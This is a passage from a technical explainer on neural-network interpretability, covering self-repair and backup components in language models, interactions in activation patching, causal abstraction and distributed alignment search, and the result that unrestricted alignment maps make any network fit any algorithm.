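McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since damage to one layer should also disrupt the layers that rely on it. For most prompts and layers it was smaller. When they replaced the output of an attention layer with outputs from other prompts, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual to the original answer. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which usually lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

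They also pointed out that a zero total effect can come from erasure, in which a later component always cancels an earlier one. Measuring only the total effect can't distinguish erasure from self-repair. But on ordinary runs, an erased component doesn't affect the output, while a component with a backup may be fully responsible for it.

It is unclear why a model would learn to repair damage that it never suffers in use. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that switches off random units, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair for one name mover in GPT-2 small grew as researchers trained the model further on the same task. The paper's explanation, that dropout and further training add backup heads, is only a hypothesis.

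### Switches and counterweights

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggests that much of the compensation is already under way before anyone intervenes, although the term "self-repair" implies a part that waits and then switches on, as G3 does. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on ordinary text. In five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer through much of the network tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not show this pattern.

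Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's contribution up or down before it reached the next layer. The correction grew and shrank roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution entirely, the next layer could add something in the same direction, which looks like a backup. They caution that so extreme a change puts the model in a state it does not normally enter, and that this response may have a different mechanism from the correction.

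In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested the switch against the alternative more directly. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to a range of values, which they call doses, on a scale where +1 is the ordinary value, −1 is the value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is halfway between.

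If a later component were a switch, its contribution would stay flat until the signal was weak enough and then rise. A component that always pushed against the signal would give a straight line. Ahmad and colleagues fitted this equation to each later component:

```
contribution = baseline + slope × dose
```

Of the 81 components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52, which they call counterweights because these components oppose the signal only while it is present. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 also predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ fairly well.

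A counterweight, a component that partly cancels a cause's effect, can also hide some of that cause's contribution, even though it isn't a backup. Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the score of the right answer and a counterweight responds by subtracting 1, for a total of 2. Removing the neuron's signal also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 2, whereas with a full backup it could have fallen by 0. This total effect of 2 correctly measures the difference the neuron makes, and is an underestimate only if we wanted the neuron's direct contribution, which is 3.

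Ahmad and colleagues think that counterweights explain self-repair in general. The evidence is weaker there, since they used a single true-or-false task and chose components whose weights already connected them to words about truth. They also checked GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test fitted a line with a negative slope. But *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026), a study of interactions, found several kinds of behaviour among the supposed backups in that model. One head hurts performance in the intact model and helps once the name movers are removed, as a strong counterweight would. Another head's contribution rises from almost nothing (0.05) to 0.31, which is closer to an understudy. Three others have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present.

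### Removing an activation and replacing it

A neuron always outputs some number, so an ablation replaces that number with another, although experimenters often describe it as removing a component. Wang and colleagues found that setting heads to 0 gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. They instead used the head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps whatever is constant across those sentences and removes what varies.

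Setting units to zero or to their average does not necessarily remove the feature. In the original small network, without the backup, zeros in H3 and H4 realise "same". Their average over the sixteen inputs is 0.25 each, and with those values the network answers "no" when the first pair matches and "yes" when it does not, as it does for "different". Zeroing the units therefore has the opposite effect to averaging them.

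The dose scale shows how this can happen in a language model. Suppose a neuron outputs 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Setting the neuron to the halfway value, 4, removes the difference between them. Setting it to 0 on the true statement gives a dose of −4, which pushes the output far past the false value. On the false statement, the same 0 gives a dose of +4, which strengthens the signal already there.

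Replacing an activation with one recorded on another run lets an experimenter test whether the answer would change if this activity were as it is for "same" instead of "different". That is the specific comparison needed to test a claim about a feature. But backups can still hide a cause. McGrath and colleagues found compensation even when they used replacements from other prompts, and the (0,0) patch, which failed because of G3, is also a replacement.

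### Interaction effects in patching

In the network with a backup, the direction in which the experimenter patched affected the result. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that this is one case of a more general phenomenon. The inputs (1,1,1,0) and (1,1,0,0) differ only in the second pair, and an experimenter can exchange the values of H3 and H4 between them.

| Input | Values of H3 and H4 | Y, original network | Y, with backup |
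|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1,0) | its own, (1,0) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (1,1,1,0) | from the other run, (0,0) | 0 | 0.01 |
| (1,1,0,0) | its own, (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,1,0,0) | from the other run, (1,0) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the original network, removing H3 and H4's signal from the first run has an effect of 0.01, and so does adding it to the second run. With the backup, removing the signal has an effect of 0, while adding it still has an effect of 0.01. The difference, 0 − 0.01 = −0.01, is the interaction, which measures how much these neurons' effect depends on activity in the rest of the network. Researchers usually patch to remove the signal, which tests whether it is necessary. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of removing it always equals the effect of adding it plus the interaction.

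For one name mover head in GPT-2 small, the interaction nearly cancels the rest of the head's effect. Patching the head's activity into a run that lacks the right name raises the margin by 2.575, but removing it from a run that has the name lowers the margin by only 0.294. The head ranks first of 144 by the first measure and twelfth by the second.

When the later computation is smooth, the size of the interaction cannot exceed a product of three quantities: how much the component's activity differs between the two runs, how much everything that bypasses it differs, and how sharply the later computation curves. If the later layers only add the two changes, there is no interaction, however large the changes are. Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved six heads gradually from one run's activity towards the other's and found that the interaction grew roughly linearly with the distance moved.

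The two directions of patching agree more when the prompts are closely matched. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two directions ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. For the sentences about Mary and John, replacing the names with three unrelated ones lowered the correlation to 0.509 in GPT-2 small and to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

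Closely matched prompts can also hide causes. If the experimenter only swaps Mary and John, both sentences still contain a repeated name, and some heads that help to detect the repetition drop out of the ranking. Less similar prompts reveal these heads because they remove the repetition. The experimenter therefore has to choose prompts based on the feature under test, since a small interaction does not guarantee that the patch varied that feature.

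### Which experiment answers which question

Experimenters have several methods for dealing with a backup, and the methods do not all measure the same thing. The table gives the result of each method on (1,1,1,0) in the network with G3 and G4.

| Experiment | Answer | Causal question |
|---|---|---|
| Set H3 and H4 to 0 and let G3 and G4 respond | no | Would the answer have changed without the signal in H3 and H4? |
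| Set H3 and H4 to 0 and freeze G3 and G4 at their ordinary values | yes | Did H3 and H4 supply the signal on this run? |
| Set all four to 0 | yes | Does the answer depend on the feature, wherever the network realises it? |

The first experiment correctly measures the total effect. This is the result someone needs to know whether disabling H3 and H4 will change the network's behaviour.

Freezing the backup reveals the cause that produced the effect. McGrath and colleagues suggest handling such cases with Joseph Halpern's theory of actual causation, which allows a test for dependence to hold other variables at the values they actually had. Measuring a direct effect goes further by freezing all the later components. This also leaves out any legitimate influence through them, so a component that works by passing information to later layers may have no direct effect. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend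 path patching, which sends a patch to one chosen component at a time. This can show whether A affects the output only through B, or affects it directly while B boosts or cancels the signal.

The last two experiments set the same values in the small network, because G3 and G4 ordinarily output 0. They differ in GPT-2 small, where the backup heads already contribute something. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, freezing the eight backups at their ordinary outputs took away a further 0.57 of the margin. This loss is the part of the repair that depended on the backups changing. Removing the backups instead of freezing them also takes away their ordinary contribution, and the combined damage was 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. Freezing also creates combinations of activity that ordinary inputs may never produce, so it can give a misleading success.

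Patching components together is the most relevant remedy when the claim is that a feature is idle, but the experimenter has to know which components to include, and measurements on the intact model may not be enough to identify them. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look identical to a useless component until the main component is removed. Their method is to remove a known set of components and look for others whose removal then matters more than before. In GPT-2 small, it ranked a documented backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 66.5 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. The evidence is weaker in other models, partly because nobody has an independent list of their backups.

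Disabling a larger group of components does not always have a larger effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that disabling the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, while disabling all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The drop is smaller because the other heads, which help while the circuit works, favour the wrong name when it is disabled. So no fixed order of adding components to the disabled group is safe, and even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and 487,344 groups of three to try.

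## How causal abstraction defines an intervention on a feature

Woodward used total cholesterol to show that a variable can be a cause even if nobody can change it while holding its components fixed. In 2004 Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines used the same example to show a different problem. Suppose a patient's total is 200, made up of 150 low-density and 50 high-density cholesterol, and a doctor sets the total to 220. Adding 20 of the low-density kind raises the risk of heart disease, but adding 20 of the high-density kind lowers it. Spirtes and Scheines called setting the total to 220 an ambiguous manipulation, because it can be done in different ways and so has no definite effect on the heart.

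An instruction to set "the second pair is the same" to "different" might be ambiguous in the same way, since an experimenter can carry it out by writing either (1,0) or (0,1) into H3 and H4. Both give the same output in the intact network. But in the damaged copy, where H4 has no effect, writing (1,0) on the input (1,1,0,0) gives "no", while writing (0,1) gives "yes".

The theory of causal abstraction defines when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. To deal with ambiguity, it requires all the patterns that count as realising a value in the simple model to have the same effect on that model's other variables.

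### One equation for two models

The detailed model here is the network, and the simple one is the algorithm with variables B1, B2 and C. Two functions connect them. One, written τ, turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an exact transformation of the network if this equation holds for every intervention i that ω translates:

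```
τ( state of the network after i )  =  state of the algorithm after ω(i)
```

In other words, intervening on the network, running it and translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention first and then running the algorithm. The equation covers the algorithm's whole state, so an intervention on B2 that produced the right answer but also disturbed B1 would violate it.

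Constructive abstraction is the special case in which each variable of the algorithm has its own group of variables in the network, and a function computes its value from that group alone. For the small network, Geiger and colleagues use these groups:

| Algorithm | Group in the network | Value |
|---|---|---|
| inputs | X1 to X4, one each | the same number |
| B1 | H1 and H2 | 1 if they are equal, 0 if not |
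| B2 | H3 and H4 | 1 if they are equal, 0 if not |
| C | Y | 1 if Y is 0 or less, 0 if not |

K1 to K4 belong to no group, so the algorithm leaves them out. An intervention can be translated only if it sets a whole group. Writing to H3 alone may change the feature, but it doesn't count as an intervention on the feature.

The patch of (0,0) on the input (1,1,1,0) brings Y to 0, and translating the resulting state gives B1 = 1, B2 = 1 and C = 1. Setting B2 to 1 in the algorithm on the same input gives the same three values, so the equation holds for this patch and input.

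With a = H1 + H2 and b = H3 + H4, the output is Y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)). On ordinary patterns, each sum is 0 for "same" and 1 for "different", so there are four cases in all.

| First pair | Second pair | Y | C computed from Y | C computed by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| same | different | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| different | same | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| different | different | 0 | 1 | 1 |

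Writing ordinary patterns into either group, or both, leads to one of these cases for every input, so the equation holds and the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

If we keep the same groups, the copy with the backup neurons G3 and G4 fails the test, because G3 restores the signal when the experimenter sets H3 and H4 to 0. If we add G3 and G4 to the group for B2, an intervention on the feature has to set all four neurons, and the equation holds again. We can therefore use the definition to correct a mistake about where a network realises a feature.

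Geiger and colleagues prove in *Causal Abstraction* that any such translation breaks down into three operations. For the small network, we first drop K1 to K4 and compute Y directly from the first hidden layer. We then merge H3 and H4 into one variable with the values (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). Finally, we merge the values (1,0) and (0,1) into "different". Manipulations can become ambiguous because of this last operation, which treats distinct states as one. Replacing the two kinds of cholesterol with their total likewise merges states that differ in their effect on the heart.

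### Which patterns count as realisers

The pattern (1,1) would violate the equation, because it counts as "same" under the rule in the table of groups, but the network answers as if the pair were different. The equation can hold only if the function for B2 is partial, meaning it is defined for (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) but not for (1,1).

Excluding patterns because they cause trouble would be cheating, so *Causal Abstraction* includes a rule for constructing the function. The experimenter runs the network on each input, records the pattern in the group, and gives that pattern the value that the algorithm's variable has on the same input. A pattern that no input produces gets no value. No input of 0s and 1s produces (1,1), so the rule excludes it regardless of its effect.

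The rule can also show that a group is wrong. Suppose an experimenter thinks that H3 alone realises the feature. H3 is 0 when X3 and X4 match, but also when X3 is 0 and X4 is 1, so 0 would have to realise both "same" and "different". No function can map 0 to both values, so the algorithm isn't an abstraction of the network when the group is H3 alone.

The result depends on which inputs we allow. If inputs can be as large as 200, (200,0) becomes a realiser of "different", and the network wrongly answers "no" on (1,0,200,0). The algorithm then no longer describes the network exactly, although the weights are the same. So we have to state the range of inputs when we claim that a network implements an algorithm, just as we do when we claim that a realiser is conditionally irrelevant.

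Even with an agreed list of realisers, the experimenter must choose which one to write into the network. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, point out that an intervention on a feature with several realisers has no unique implementation, and they add a rule that selects the realiser closest to the current activity. Abstraction guarantees that the choice won't affect the algorithm's variables, but it may affect things the algorithm leaves out. For example, (1,0) and (0,1) differ in which number is larger, and another part of a bigger network might use that information.

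### What the definition adds to the exclusion debate

In causal abstraction, intervening on a feature means setting its group of neurons to any activity pattern admitted as a realiser of the chosen value, then letting the rest of the network run. Baumgartner's argument relied on a test in which the feature changes while its neurons stay fixed. That test doesn't arise in causal abstraction, because the feature and the neurons belong to different models. The experimenter instead shows that the result is the same whichever realiser is used.

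Causal abstraction therefore already includes the requirement about realisers that Woodward had to add to his amended definition. It also improves on the suggestion that we leave the neurons out of the causal model. The algorithm omits them all, but the equation compares the algorithm's predictions with the behaviour of the full network, which a hidden confounder would still affect.

Whether the feature causes anything beyond what its realisers cause remains open. Every intervention on B2 consists of writing activations, and every resulting change in C is a redescription of a change in Y that the network's formulas already predict. An epiphenomenalist or a follower of Kim can therefore accept the equation in every case. An interventionist will reply that B2 meets the same standard for being a cause in the algorithm as H3 does in the network, and that this is enough. Geiger and colleagues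 start from a broadly interventionist account of explanation, so their theory shows what that account implies for features but can't be used to defend it.

### Features spread over many neurons

The small network is unusually convenient because each feature has its own neurons. Suppose we mix the first hidden layer by replacing H1 to H4 with four new activations:

```
M1 = 0.8·H1 − 0.6·H3        M3 = 0.6·H1 + 0.8·H3
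M2 = 0.8·H2 − 0.6·H4        M4 = 0.6·H2 + 0.8·H4
```

We also adjust the next layer's weights to undo the mixing, so the mixed copy gives the same answer as the original on every input. Geometrically, the change rotates the axes.

No set of whole neurons produces the predicted answer in every case when patched, because each neuron carries information about both pairs. For example, M3 and M4 together contain enough information to work out whether the second pair matches, but patching them produces the predicted answer for only 160 of the 256 combinations of base and source, or 62.5 per cent. One failure occurs when the base is (1,1,1,0), which gives a mixed layer of (−0.6, 0, 0.8, 0), and M3 and M4 are patched from the source (1,1,0,0), where both are 0. The algorithm predicts "yes", but M1 is still −0.6, and Y comes to about 0.48, which means "no".

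The solution is to patch in the original coordinates. An alignment map re-describes the layer's activations as new variables, some of which match features. In the mixed copy, the map R recovers H1 to H4 from M1 to M4, and the last two coordinates belong to the second pair. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define the patch in such coordinates. With one source input, it is:

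```
new activity = R⁻¹( P₀·R·base  +  P₁·R·source )
```

Here "base" and "source" are the layer's activations on the two inputs. P₁ keeps the coordinates that belong to the feature and sets the others to 0, P₀ does the opposite, and R⁻¹ converts the result back into neuron activations. With this patch, the mixed copy matches the algorithm in all 256 cases.

The same change to the feature now sets the neurons to different values depending on the base. Setting the second pair to "same" on (1,1,1,0) changes M1 from −0.6 to 0. On (1,0,1,0), where the first pair is mismatched, it changes M1 from 0.2 to 0.8. This is not an intervention in the simple sense of fixing certain neurons at certain values, so one may question whether it is an intervention at all.

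*Causal Abstraction* defines an intervention on a feature by two conditions that describe how ordinary interventions combine. Interventions on different variables must give the same result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable must override the first. The rotated patch meets both conditions. An operation that reverses a feature's current value, rather than setting the feature to a particular value, fails the second condition because applying it twice restores the original value.

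### When blocks of variables keep their meaning

Two networks trained separately may encode the same feature in different coordinates. Zaghw and colleagues take a representation divided into blocks, with one feature per block, and work out which reversible changes of coordinates always preserve every constructive abstraction built on those blocks.

Their theorem, from October 2026, allows two kinds of change. The coordinates within a block can change in any reversible way, and they can then move to new positions as long as each feature's block moves with them. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction, though a particular abstraction may survive it. Rotating H3 and H4 within their block is therefore guaranteed to preserve every abstraction. The mixed copy combines H1 with H3, which belong to different blocks, so it has no such guarantee.

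Zaghw and colleagues illustrate the limit with a change that loses no information. In the algorithm's terms, suppose we replace B1 with D, which is 1 if B1 and B2 differ and 0 if they are equal. We can recover B1 from D and B2 together, but not from D alone. To set B1 to 0, we would have to copy the current value of B2 into D, so the operation no longer sets a variable to a fixed value. The equation still holds if we translate the operations suitably, but the features no longer have separate locations.

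For an experimenter, the theorem means that only the block as a whole matters, not the individual coordinates inside it. The formula for the rotated patch has the same property, because rotating the feature's coordinates among themselves doesn't change the patch.

The theorem assumes that someone has already found the blocks and an exact abstraction. Zaghw and colleagues also tried an approximate version on synthetic data, using autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. They edited a feature in one autoencoder and transferred the edit to the four of ten separately trained autoencoders that reconstructed the data well enough to be included. The edited outputs had an error of at most 0.012 on a normalised scale, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction. This is encouraging for a controlled case, in which the autoencoders' design matched the process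 that generated the data.

### Learning the alignment map

In a trained network nobody knows R in advance. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn it, and the method works as follows:

1. Train a network on the task and freeze its weights.
2. Choose an algorithm, a layer, and the number of coordinates for each feature.
3. For many pairs of base and source inputs, compute the algorithm's answer on the base with the feature set to its value on the source.
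4. Apply the rotated patch to the network and compare its answer with the algorithm's.
5. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent, which means making repeated small changes that reduce the disagreement.

The training objective is to find the rotation that minimises the total disagreement:

```
sum over (base, source) of
   Loss( network's answer after the patch through R,
         algorithm's answer after the matching intervention )
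```

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of patched runs in which the network gives the same answer as the high-level causal model. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and they are equally common, guessing would score about 50 per cent.

The original experiment used a larger version of the task with two pairs of objects. Each object was a random list of numbers, and the network, which had three hidden layers, answered perfectly on objects that it had not met in training. Geiger and colleagues compared DAS with two ways of matching features to whole neurons. One was a search through groups of neighbouring neurons, and the other took the neurons closest to the rotation that DAS had learned. These are the best scores for the algorithm that computes both relations:

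| Method | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| search through groups of neurons | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| neurons closest to the learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The scores in later layers are lower, probably because the network has by then begun to combine the two relations into an answer. The perfect score in the first layer is the best of three runs, measured on the same data used to learn the rotation.

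Geiger and colleagues also tested whether the coordinates for "the first pair is the same" were just storing the objects themselves. They searched within those coordinates for the identity of the first object and got an IIA of 0.51, about what guessing would give. A second experiment shows why this is better evidence for an abstract feature than the perfect score alone. The language model BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another, as "a man is in a car" follows from "a man is in a taxi". DAS found a perfect match for a feature recording whether one word implies the other. But those coordinates could be split almost perfectly, with an IIA of up to 0.98, into separate representations of the two words. They stored the words' identities, from which a later layer could compute the relation.

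Because the search adjusts the rotation to raise the score, Geiger and colleagues also ran it on untrained networks with random weights. In small networks, the search did no better than chance. The score rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input, because a large random layer gives the search more directions to choose from. A high IIA from a very wide layer is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from a narrow one.

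More recent work tests whether features found this way are useful beyond the data used to find them. Geiger and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who located features in language models with linear alignment maps and used them to predict how the models would behave on variants of a task. For instance, a model that can tell whether a price in Canadian dollars lies between two amounts should still be able to do so when the price is in Turkish lira. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they processed the new input with the algorithm they already used for familiar inputs. A rotation that merely fitted its training data would be unlikely to predict this.

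### Reading a score below 100 per cent

Large networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly. *Causal Abstraction* treats an imperfect match as an approximate abstraction, which requires a measure of similarity between states, a probability for each intervention, and a way of summarising the results. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) scores each answer as right or wrong and averages the scores. Other researchers have proposed using the largest discrepancy instead, because an average can obscure one bad failure among many successes.

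The average depends on which interventions the experimenter chooses. The damaged copy, which scores 75 per cent overall, fails on every patch from a source with X3 = 0 and X4 = 1 and succeeds on every other patch. Its score could therefore range from 100 per cent, if the experimenter used no such sources, to 0, if they used only those. It is 75 per cent because a quarter of the sources expose the fault, so it doesn't measure the degree to which the network uses the feature.

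Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, defines such a score as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions, which makes the choice of distribution explicit. In one test, the detailed model was a network that recognises handwritten digits, and the simple model was a version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Asiaee swapped activations between images and checked whether the two models still gave the same answer. They agreed 99.0 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being swapped, but 68.9 per cent of the time when that chance was 50 per cent.

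Once the distribution is fixed, there is still the ordinary uncertainty of a sample. The simplest method in Asiaee's paper gives the number of tests n needed to estimate a score to within ε, with a probability δ of being wrong:

```
n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)
```

Estimating the score to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence takes 738 tests, and estimating it to within 1 point takes about 18,400. But this formula applies only if the experimenter decides on the number of tests in advance. If she watches the score and stops when it looks good, she will overstate it. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid whenever she stops. A version that adapts to how much the results vary needed 64 tests to establish that the digit models agreed at least 90 per cent of the time under the milder swaps, compared with 1,141 for a simpler version.

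An experimenter may also want to look for failures, which would normally bias the average. Suppose she finds the fault in the damaged copy and draws half of her sources from the quarter of sources that expose it. Her raw score falls to 50 per cent. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by the test's probability under the original distribution divided by the probability she gave it. Each success then counts 1.5 times and each failure 0.5 times, and the score returns to 75 per cent.

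Selection creates a bias in the other direction. If she tries many candidate locations and reports the best, the interval has to account for all of them. The perfect DAS score had no such correction.

These guarantees concern the accuracy of the estimate. Asiaee distinguishes this from whether the chosen abstraction captures the network's causal structure, which we can't determine by running more tests from the same distribution. The damaged copy and the copy with a backup have the same score even when we run all 256 combinations, which eliminates sampling error. Adding G3 and G4 to the feature's group raises the score of the copy with a backup to 100 per cent. No regrouping or rotation can raise the damaged copy's score to 100 per cent, because that copy gives wrong answers even when nobody intervenes.

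## Why unrestricted mappings make every network fit every algorithm

The alignment maps that Geiger, Wu and colleagues learned with DAS were rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function. Other functions might reveal features that no rotation can, but if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, an experimenter can match almost any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. She could then "intervene" on a feature of her choice and get the predicted output, whether or not the network ordinarily uses that feature.

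### Rocks that compute

Philosophers raised this problem about physical objects before it came up for neural networks. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that almost any physical object implements almost any computation, and John Searle made a similar argument in 1992. Suppose a simple machine passes through the states P, Q, P, Q in four seconds. A rock also passes through four physical states in that time, as its temperature drifts. If we count the first and third of these as P and the other two as Q, the rock has gone through the same sequence as the machine. If a mapping like this were enough to implement a computation, the claim that a brain performs some computation would be trivial, because rocks would perform it too.

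David Chalmers replied that to implement a computation, an object must share its causal structure. The mapping for the rock covers only the states that actually occurred, not what the rock would have done from a different starting state. Chalmers also required each component of the computation's state to correspond to its own part of the object, and those parts to affect one another as the components do.

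Causal abstraction makes this reply more precise by requiring matching interventions to have matching effects, which rules out the rock. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that the definition becomes trivial again if the alignment map is unrestricted. Geiger and colleagues consider this an even stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones, because it applies to an account that already includes causes and counterfactuals.

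### A map that contains the answers

A rival algorithm illustrates the idea of the proof. The usual algorithm compares X1 with X2 and X3 with X4, while a crosswise algorithm compares X1 with X3 and X2 with X4. Each outputs "yes" if its two comparisons have the same result. When every input is 0 or 1, the two algorithms always give the same answer, because each outputs "yes" exactly when an even number of inputs are 1.

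Now take some network that solves the task and has a layer with a different pattern of activations for each of the sixteen inputs. Number the inputs from 1 to 16. We can fit the crosswise algorithm to this network in four steps:

1. Describe the pattern for each input by two new coordinates, both equal to the input's number, so that input 5 becomes (5,5).
2. Assign the first coordinate to the feature "X1 equals X3". To find the feature's value, look up the input with that number and compare its X1 with its X3.
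3. Patch the first coordinate from input 9 into a run on input 5. The result is (9,5), which no ordinary run produces.
4. Decide which activations (9,5) will stand for, choosing a pattern that makes the later layers give the answer that the crosswise algorithm predicts.

We make a choice like the one in step 4 for each of the 240 combinations of different base and source inputs. The other 16 combinations patch an input into itself, which changes nothing, so the network gives its ordinary correct answer. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore 100 per cent. We could build another map in the same way for the usual algorithm, or for any other algorithm that solves the task. The patches succeed because we worked out the answers with the algorithm and stored them in the map, so their success is no evidence of how the network itself solves the task.

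Sutter and colleagues prove the general result from five assumptions:

- **Countable inputs.** One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
- **No lost information.** Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- **Reachable outputs.** At every layer, each possible answer has some pattern of activations that makes the network give it.
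- **Enough room.** The network has a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that matches the algorithm, and at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- **A correct network.** The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

Given these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network under some alignment map, as long as the patches use activations from actual runs. The proof builds the map one layer at a time. Each new coordinate identifies the whole run, as the numbers did above, and a spare coordinate preserves this information when a patch overwrites the others. The proof also uses the fact that there are far more possible patterns of activations than runs. If one pattern clearly produces an answer, so do all patterns close enough to it, so there are always enough unused patterns to give each patched combination its own. This keeps the map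 reversible.

The theorem doesn't apply to the small network in these examples, because that network loses information. The inputs (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0) both leave all of H1 to H4 at 0. Suppose we patch this layer to set "X1 equals X3" to true on each input. The crosswise algorithm predicts "yes" for the first input, where X2 equals X4, and "no" for the second, where they differ. But the two runs are identical from this layer on, so the same patch must give the same result in both, and at least one prediction will be wrong under any map, however complicated.

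This way of ruling out an algorithm doesn't depend on the choice of map, but it may rarely be available in practice. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly loses no information about its input, if we ignore rounding. They also checked 1,280,000 inputs to a small trained network and found no two with the same hidden activations.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or that a learned map would work on other inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme form of overfitting.

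### Fitting algorithms to untrained networks

To see what is possible in practice, Sutter and colleagues repeated the DAS experiment on two pairs of objects, where each object was a random list of numbers. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 16 neurons and compared three kinds of alignment map. One left the neurons as they were, one was linear, and the third was a reversible neural network that could represent complicated non-linear functions. They measured IIA on inputs they had not used to fit the map.

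With linear maps, IIA was much lower in the third layer than in the first, as in the original experiment. That pattern had seemed to show where the network stored the two relations, but it disappeared with the non-linear map, which gave close to perfect IIA in every layer. In the best of five runs, the non-linear map also reached over 80 per cent on networks with random weights, which had never learned to compare anything. Guessing would give about 50 per cent.

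A more striking experiment used language models from the Pythia family, which is available in several sizes and at many stages of training. The models had to complete a sentence about two people with the recipient's name, a task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 small. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, and it then outputs the other person's name.

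Sutter and colleagues tested models with up to 410 million parameters. For the largest, a non-linear map with eight layers gave near-perfect IIA at every stage of training, although the model began to solve the task only around step 3,000. IIA was perfect even for models with random weights, at every size. They could also align the algorithm with the models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which fail at the task even after full training. These two models had lower IIA after training than before it, perhaps because small models develop activations late in training that are harder for a map to tell apart.

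The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, but a network can also match an algorithm for a task it cannot do. Its high IIA comes from runs that combine two different sentences, where the map could be fitted to produce a state that leads to the right name, so even a perfect IIA on these runs doesn't establish that the model can do the task. When the base and the source are the same sentence, the map cancels out and the model gives its ordinary answer, which may be wrong. A model that fails the task therefore cannot satisfy the full definition of abstraction, which also covers runs without an intervention.

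Sutter and colleagues tried five separately trained versions of the 410-million-parameter model and could not align one of them, although it had learned the task. They suspect they had not trained the map well enough.

One algorithm for the pairs of objects also stayed near 50 per cent with every kind of map. It copies the first object into an intermediate variable, then computes the answer from this copy and the other three objects. A map that fits this algorithm has to recover the exact first object rather than whether two objects match. The non-linear map scored below 55 per cent even on its 1,280,000 training examples. When trained on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99 per cent on them, so it could apparently memorise the small set but not the large one.

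The trained network had kept the information about the first object, but in a form that was hard to use. In the third layer, the closest pairs of inputs with the same two relations were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest pairs that differed in at least one relation were about 0.015 apart. The network had moved inputs with the same relations close together, which is some evidence that it relied on those relations. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of learning the maps as a practical limit on the theorem. That limit applies to this algorithm, but several others still reached near-perfect scores.

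### A circuit with no variable for the second pair

Nobody can easily inspect the maps in these experiments, but Geiger and colleagues give an example that one can check by hand. XNOR is a function that gives 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. The usual algorithm uses it three times. A shortcut circuit has the same inputs and answer, but different variables in between:

```
Usual algorithm            Shortcut circuit

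B1 = XNOR(X1, X2)          D1 = XNOR(X1, X2)
B2 = XNOR(X3, X4)          D2 = XNOR(XNOR(X1, X2), XNOR(X3, X4))
C  = XNOR(B1, B2)          C  = D2
```

The circuit computes the complete answer, D2, from the four inputs in a single step, as if from a table with sixteen rows, and C copies D2. No variable records whether the second pair matches. D1 records whether the first pair matches, but no other formula uses D1.

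We can still describe the circuit as if it ran the usual algorithm, with this map:

```
B1 = D1                    B2 = XNOR(D1, D2)
```

On the input (1,1,1,0), D1 is 1 and D2 is 0, so the map gives B2 = 0, which is correct because the second pair differs. The map is also reversible, since D2 = XNOR(B1, B2).

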